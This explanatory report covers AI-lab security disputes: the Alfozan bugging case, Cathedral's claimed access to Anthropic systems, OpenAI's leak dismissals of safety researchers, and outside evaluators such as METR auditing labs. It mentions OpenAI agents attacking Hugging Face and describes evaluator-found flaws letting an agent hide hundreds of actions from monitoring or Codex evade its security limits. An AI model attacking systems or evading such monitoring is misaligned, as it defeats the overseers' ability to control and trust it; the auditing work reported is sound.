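| Alfozan used, or tried to use, a device to intercept conversations | Prosecutors, in an indictment of 27 October | Charged; he pleads not guilty |
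| He recorded dozens of OpenAI meetings, many touching on possible trade secrets | Prosecutors, in arguments over bail | Not tested at trial |
| He stole trade secrets | Prosecutors say he probably intercepted some | No such charge |
| He acted for Saudi Arabia | Officials raised the possibility | No such charge; he denies it |

The charge carries up to five years in prison. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* notes that the indictment doesn't charge him with theft of trade secrets or economic espionage, although its headline presents him as guilty.

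In a filing of 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, some with AI-generated transcripts, sorted by date and renamed according to their content. They said he also appeared to have uploaded at least some recordings to the file-sharing service Dropbox, and had a photograph of a confidential document about a partnership with another company. His lawyer had argued in a filing three days earlier that he had "no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and had given investigators access to his phone. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports both filings.

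If the prosecutors are right, recordings like these could reveal much more than dinner conversation. People at an internal meeting discuss details they would leave out in front of friends, and a recording preserves exact settings that a listener would soon forget. But uploading a file to Dropbox doesn't show that anyone else listened to it.

The evidence about Saudi Arabia is harder to interpret. Prosecutors said that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit Alfozan for an AI project there, and that he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyers said he was working towards American citizenship and had an interview for it on 6 November. Many AI engineers get job offers from abroad, so the recruitment attempts alone prove little. Prosecutors themselves wrote in October that he might have wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign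 government or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

Judge Alex Tse, who had kept Alfozan in jail in October, agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," and reports that prosecutors had told the court they weren't aware of any evidence of espionage or stolen trade secrets. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), a blog post that relays CNBC, has a weaker version, in which the defence's motion says prosecutors had admitted to finding "no new evidence" for those theories. At the hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, but he was an engineer at the company and may have had some of it for his work.

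Judge Tse was deciding whether Alfozan should wait for his trial in jail, not whether he was guilty. Prosecutors say their investigation isn't finished. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

A jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, over a scheme to pass information about users to Saudi Arabia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. The case shows that a foreign government can recruit a technology company's employees, though it involved users' identities, not research.

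### Cathedral's claim about Anthropic's Slack

The start-up Cathedral Systems said in October 2026 that it had reached Slack channels where Anthropic staff discussed the company's most advanced models. Its researchers were taking part in an Anthropic programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws. They exploited flaws in business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies, and their AI agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salary data and Slack messages, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised by Inc. Russia.

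Anthropic confirmed part of this. It said the researchers had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held basic account records and some customers' and partners' contact details. It said they had not reached customers' messages, the models' answers, source code or model weights. Anthropic added that it had noticed the activity before Cathedral reported it, had closed the access the same day, and had found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

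Cathedral's and Anthropic's accounts overlap less than they seem to. Cathedral's most interesting claim concerns staff discussions of models, but Anthropic's published list of what the researchers did and didn't reach doesn't mention those discussions, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim. Even if the claim is true, Cathedral may have found a way into a channel without reading what was there, and it says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

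Both companies have an interest in how the incident is presented. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral sells cybersecurity, has contracts with three federal agencies and gains customers if people think the labs are easy to break into. Marc Andreessen, who said publicly that he assumed foreign spies had fully penetrated the American labs, sits on Cathedral's board. Alex Stamos, who runs information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings, called them serious and thought Anthropic could have handled its outside software better.

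### Reports of spies at events and in relationships

In October 2025 *The Times* of London reported that Chinese and Russian agents were using seduction to get secrets from Silicon Valley. Its main named source was James Mulvenon of Pamir Consulting, a firm that advises companies on risks from China. He said he was receiving a great many sophisticated LinkedIn requests from young Chinese women, and that two women had tried to get into a conference in Virginia about the risks of Chinese investment. The organisers turned them away. An unnamed former counter-intelligence official described a Russian woman who had married a colleague at an American aerospace company.

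Mulvenon has expertise in the subject, but his firm also sells advice about it. The LinkedIn requests could have come from spies, fraudsters or salespeople. Nobody established who the two women at the conference were working for, if anyone. The marriage story includes no name or court record to check.

The numbers in the coverage don't show how often spies get AI secrets through relationships or at parties. One was an estimate that intellectual property theft costs the American economy up to $600 billion a year, which includes counterfeit goods and pirated software. Another was a congressional committee's count of more than 60 Chinese espionage cases in four years, which covers many kinds of activity besides seduction. *The Times* identified no algorithmic secret that a lab had lost through a relationship or at a party, and no court had found such a loss.

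There is more evidence in a case from November 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, admitted to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia's chips. American intelligence agencies determined that she had been in contact with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security during the affair, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Western Standard's *Nvidia unanimously brings back Jensen Huang as CEO*. Beijing called the espionage allegations unfounded.

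Contact with an intelligence officer doesn't show what she learned or passed on. Myers and Moran (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after affair with alleged Chinese spy*, report that Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe that its secrets were compromised. But the board said this on the day it announced its investigation, before the investigation could have been finished. Huang resigned, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. President Trump had pressed for his return. He cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had no evidence of Huang breaking the law, according to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. Huang could have acted lawfully and still accidentally revealed confidential information. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia board reinstates Huang as president and CEO as probe continues* reports that independent directors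 are continuing the company's inquiry. Three House committees also planned to interview Huang, according to Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

### Why nationality is a poor warning sign

A manager who responds to stories like these by suspecting every Chinese or Saudi colleague will mostly suspect innocent people. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 500 of them born abroad, and three of the 1,000 are collecting information for a foreign government, two born abroad and one not. A manager who suspects everyone born abroad will be wrong about 498 people and will miss the third collector. These numbers are invented, but the result will be similar whenever collectors are rare and foreign-born researchers are common.

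Nationality matters somewhat, because a government can threaten a researcher's relatives in their home country. But a lab needs to hear about such threats early, and a researcher who already feels under suspicion is less likely to report one. A lab can protect against collectors of any nationality by restricting a secret to the people who need it.

Under federal and California law, OpenAI can't refuse to employ people because of their nationality, the Star-Advertiser reports. The law allows narrow exceptions, such as when a government contract requires citizenship. Export rules can also require a company to get a licence before it shows certain controlled technology to a foreign employee, even inside the United States, but the company can't use those rules as a general excuse for discrimination. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claims that its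 export checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

Suspicion harms a field that recruits from all over the world. By some measures, China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, told the *New York Times* in 2024, "We need the best and brightest minds working on this technology," though he accepted that this involved some risk.

Such suspicion can make researchers consider leaving a country, and those who leave take years of know-how with them. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties. Several of those cases collapsed. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States and found that 72% didn't feel safe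 as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

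## Investigating a suspected leak while keeping safety concerns heard

Suppose a newspaper reports that Lab A has found a way to rescue failing training runs, and Lab A's security staff want to know who talked. Mara looks like the culprit because she told her housemates about the method a week earlier, but none of them spoke to a reporter. The newspaper's source was someone else on her team. If Lab A dismisses Mara over the article, the real source will still work there and could leak again.

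### What a fair investigation has to show

An employer should be able to show four things before it dismisses someone for leaking:

1. The information was secret.
2. This person disclosed it.
3. The rule against disclosing it was clear.
4. The penalty is for the disclosure and not for dissent.

As with Mara and Tom, it doesn't matter here whether a rival used the information.

A contract clause alone doesn't make a rule clear. If managers have watched staff discuss similar work with outsiders for a year without objecting, an employee can reasonably think they allow it. Whether a company dismissed someone for dissent is the hardest point to settle, because companies rarely record that as the reason. The best check is probably how the company treated people who broke the same rule but hadn't criticised it.

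Searching for a leaker also turns up other things. Suppose one employee in ten has something on their phone that breaks a company rule, such as a remark to a friend about a deadline. If security staff look through 12 phones, the chance that they find at least one such breach is

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72

They will probably find someone to dismiss even if the newspaper's source isn't among the 12. They could guard against this by deciding before the search what would count as evidence about the article, and treating anything else they find as they would in an ordinary week.

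### Aschenbrenner and the brainstorming document

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Izmailov had worked on the same team before moving to reasoning research. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, but neither outlet could say what the two men had leaked.

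Aschenbrenner gave his side on the Dwarkesh Podcast that June. He said he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document he had written about the safety and security measures AGI would require, asking for their comments, about six months before his dismissal. He said he had removed anything sensitive first, and that colleagues shared such documents all the time. When he asked what had been confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was no secret, because it matched the superalignment team's publicly announced goal.

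He believed the real reason for his dismissal was his memo about OpenAI's weak security. He had shared it with board members after a serious security incident, and HR had given him an official warning for doing so. He said OpenAI later told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. Investigators had also asked about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company, and he hadn't signed the letter in which most of OpenAI's staff demanded that the board resign after it removed Sam Altman.

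OpenAI's complaints went beyond Aschenbrenner's sharing of the document. According to Aschenbrenner, the company said he hadn't been forthcoming because he couldn't remember whom he had sent it to. He replied that the document's sharing settings would have shown the recipients. OpenAI also objected to his telling a think tank and a friend that he expected the government to take over AGI development.

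OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told *The New York Times* that July that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure. They can't both be right about the memo, and no public record shows who is. Aschenbrenner turned down equity worth nearly $1 million because he wouldn't sign OpenAI's exit terms. Telling his story therefore cost him money, which makes it more believable that he meant what he said, but he may still have left out facts that favoured OpenAI.

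If he described the document accurately, the case against him was weak on the first point, because a planning date doesn't help a rival train a model. But he decided for himself what was sensitive enough to remove, and a reviewer would need to read the document to tell whether he judged correctly. The public has almost no information for judging Izmailov's case.

### The inquiry after the Astra article

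On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account of what led to the dismissals is the *Wall Street Journal* report that Hindustan Times carried three weeks later.

All three had helped write a 2025 paper urging companies to keep their models' chains of thought readable. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies should avoid designs that hide the reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. In August he and others wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI. Balesni says the company authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending it.

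Korbak also had an official reason to talk to Greenblatt. When OpenAI let METR look into its agents' attack on Hugging Face, it put Korbak on the team that worked with METR, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Mia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep METR away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR wouldn't get enough access.

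Within weeks of The Information's September article about Astra's design, OpenAI began a leak investigation. Security staff called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Balesni's Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the three had set their chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings, all at two in the afternoon.

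Greenblatt told the *Journal*, "I take confidentiality very seriously and never share such information with reporters." METR has since hired him, evidently undeterred by the suspicion.

For OpenAI's suspicion to be right, someone at the company must have told Greenblatt about Astra's design, and Greenblatt must have told the reporter. The three researchers deny telling Greenblatt, and he denies telling the reporter. If an employee told Greenblatt but he didn't tell the reporter, the employee broke a confidence, but the article had a different source. OpenAI's public statements don't accuse any of the three of being that source.

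The deleted messages are poor evidence about either link. Suppose 50 people knew about the design and one of them leaked it, so each starts with a 2% chance of being the leaker. Suppose also that 90% of leakers would use disappearing messages and that 60% of other people do, since many in Silicon Valley regard them as ordinary security. Finding them on someone's phone raises the chance only to

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6) ≈ 0.03

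These numbers are invented, but the increase will be small wherever the habit is common. An employer can still object that deleting work messages breaks its rules on keeping records. That is a separate charge, and it is fair only if staff knew the rule.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI gave the researchers different reasons. Korbak says the company told him he had broken its trust by dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he took this to refer to how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

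Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. According to her account in UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, which relays TechCrunch, OpenAI had given her access to the mailbox for recruiting work, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she finished. She says she still had access nearly a year later, accidentally opened a confidential message in a phone app, and told the executive soon afterwards. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with the access itself. The spokeswoman may have meant that OpenAI objected to how Wang used it, but Wang says she didn't share what she had read.

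OpenAI was less specific in public. In its first statement, it said the three had handled information "outside established company procedures", and CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that the company also spoke of a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express. They insisted that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) notes that this statement didn't mention Signal. The spokeswoman later told the *Journal* that using the app wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

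The research leaders were referring to a letter the three had published on 8 October, addressed to OpenAI's board and safety committees. In it, the three wrote that they had "acted in line with OpenAI's mission and within the working norms of the time". They denied being the source of the Astra article and said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives in their dealings with outside organisations. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and not to use the dismissals as an excuse for ending those partnerships.

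According to the three researchers, OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had allegedly mishandled. OpenAI has some good reasons to say little in public, since it normally keeps personnel matters private and describing a leaked secret would leak it again. Those reasons don't explain why it would withhold the details from the researchers, who would already know the information if they had mishandled it.

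Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation." The timing is consistent with that claim, since they had spent the summer arguing for more outside access and against less readable designs. But OpenAI had already tolerated a lot from them. The Standard reports that on 10 September Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. He kept his job for another three weeks, either because OpenAI didn't mind such remarks or because it was waiting for a better reason to fire him.

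A clumsy investigation could also have led to the same result, even if nobody planned to punish dissent. Security staff under pressure to find a leaker would naturally start with the people who talked to outsiders most, and at OpenAI those included safety researchers whose work required such contact. After the *Journal*'s report, Balesni wrote that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

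| What the employer has to show | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Balesni and Korbak, 2026 | Wang, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The information was secret | He says it wasn't | OpenAI calls it sensitive but hasn't described it | The executive's email was confidential |
| This person disclosed it | He agrees that he shared the document | They deny leaking anything | She denies it |
| The rule was clear | He says colleagues did the same | OpenAI says so; they say they followed the norms of the time | OpenAI had left her with the access |
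| The penalty wasn't for dissent | He says the memo decided it; OpenAI denies that | Balesni thinks it was; OpenAI denies it | She calls the circumstances suspicious; OpenAI denies it |

Someone without inside access can't fill in the table any better than this, but an outside lawyer reporting to the board probably could. The lawyer could read the surviving messages, ask OpenAI which secret it meant, and find out how many other employees used Signal with outside researchers and kept their jobs. The explanation about channels would look weak if 40 did and OpenAI dismissed only the two who had argued with management, but much stronger if it dismissed everyone it caught.

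### Whether colleagues stopped talking

Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Balesni wrote that they were confused about what to believe and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to him or to outside groups, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC article. Wang said she worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on.

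All of this comes from the three people OpenAI dismissed, who have good reason to stress the harm. OpenAI, which has just as much reason to play it down, replied that staff debate safety every day, often very critically, and that many of its researchers work productively with outside organisations. Frightened employees would be unlikely to contradict the company publicly, so their silence is weak evidence for either account.

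Still, some fear would be a reasonable response to what OpenAI had told its staff. An employee who wanted to avoid the same punishment couldn't tell whether to stay off Signal, turn off disappearing messages, avoid Greenblatt or stop criticising the company's designs, so the safest course was to do all four. If a company explains which act it is punishing, other employees can keep doing the things it isn't punishing.

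When many people know about a problem, it is normally harder to keep secret, and a warning is more likely to get out. But even modest fear among them could make an evaluator much less likely to hear about it. Suppose five engineers know about a serious gap in a monitoring system, and each independently has a 30% chance of mentioning it to METR. The chance that METR hears about it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the engineers become nervous and each has only a 10% chance of mentioning it, that figure falls to 41%.

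Evaluators such as METR could find out whether this is happening by counting how many employees volunteer information in private interviews and asking the others whether they know what they are allowed to say. METR proposed on 14 October that AI developers allow such interviews, according to a Reuters report that Channel NewsAsia carried. Employees would probably answer an evaluator who promises confidentiality more honestly than a company survey.

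Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. A useful rule would specify the organisations, the messaging system, the off-limits subjects and whom to ask when in doubt. It would also specify what the company may search if it suspects a leak. None of this would reveal a secret, so the company could publish it.

### Arguing over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This gives staff a permitted way to discuss risks with outsiders, but the companies feared it would also create a new way for secrets to leak. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, describes the precautions they considered. Lab employees might watch the evaluators work, and an evaluator placed at one lab might have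 to stay away from the others during the job.

According to Reuters' sources, as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was asking only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

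More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders had already signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators have full editorial control and receive no payment that depends on their findings. They also wanted each company to admit several organisations, which would publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff.

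The arrangements that followed protect different things.

| Arrangement | What the limits protect | What readers can't see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood | Internal code and details of how to defeat the monitoring | Most of a 61-page report, and what OpenAI cut from the summary |
| METR's access to Anthropic since October | Model architecture, customers and legal advice | Any risk that depends on the architecture |
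| METR's November report on Anthropic | Evidence of what is speeding up Anthropic's research | Most of the evidence that persuaded METR |

### Anthropic's three levels

The six METR researchers at Anthropic have company laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch, the company encourages employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. An Anthropic researcher who wants to tell METR about a problem therefore doesn't have to use Signal or guess whether she is allowed to share it.

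METR is at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at this level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can remove certain details, but the evaluators can challenge the removals in public. METR has similar publication rights and much wider access.

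The accounts differ on architecture. TechCrunch, as relayed, lists it among the things Anthropic can have METR remove from a publication, while Reuters and the *Journal* report that Anthropic doesn't show it to METR at all. METR could still say whether the architecture worried it if Anthropic had only removed the details from the publication, but not if METR had never seen them.

The Astra dispute was also about architecture. An evaluator without access to a model's architecture can test how well its chain of thought reveals what the model is doing, but would have trouble finding out whether a design change had made the chain of thought less revealing. The evaluator also couldn't warn the public that the next design would be harder to monitor.

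Anthropic's caution protects less than it may seem to. If each person who knows a secret has a 0.01% chance of disclosing it in any month, telling six evaluators as well as 50 employees raises the chance of a leak within a year from about 5.8% to only 6.5%. But evaluators deal with several labs, so anything they let slip is more likely to reach someone who can use it.

They can also be hacked. METR's list of updates includes two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

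### Three weeks inside OpenAI

OpenAI had tried something more limited that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI lent them never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

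They found several new weaknesses. One could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions from the monitoring system. Another might have let Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, get round its security limits and do anything on a computer that its user could do. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't checked the repairs.

The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and under this agreement METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what it removed. OpenAI has good reason to keep a flaw secret while an agent or a hacker could still use it, but less reason once it has repaired the flaw. Readers of the summary learn that serious problems existed but can't judge whether the omitted ones were worse.

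METR and Redwood had accepted these terms for a trial. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they said they hadn't meant the pilot to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public. They expected later evaluations to be more open.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's November report

METR's longest study inside a lab began before Anthropic gave it the October access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that this work was separate from the company's commitment to admit evaluators.

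In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI was responsible for most of the speedup. METR also reported that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence.

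Readers can check METR's published estimate that Anthropic's index of benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, according to thezvi. This conclusion matters most for the future, and it most needs a second opinion because METR said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

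METR interviewed about 15 staff members, but the interviews excluded especially sensitive subjects, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He may well be right, since a list of the methods that had doubled a leading lab's pace would help a rival far more than anything in the press reports about Q* or Orion. But a company would want to keep such a list secret even if it posed no danger to anyone, and readers can't tell which of his two reasons explains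 a particular deletion.

Despite the redactions, METR still published a finding that embarrassed Anthropic. In a separate review, it compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other unpublished data. METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. An evaluator that can publish such a finding has some independence, even when it can't show its evidence.

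Readers still have to trust METR. It doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but it accepts access and free model use from the companies it evaluates, and a company that disliked its findings could invite someone else next time. A second evaluator could read the full report of about 100 pages and publish only whether it agreed with each conclusion. Rivals would learn almost nothing from this about how Anthropic trains its models.
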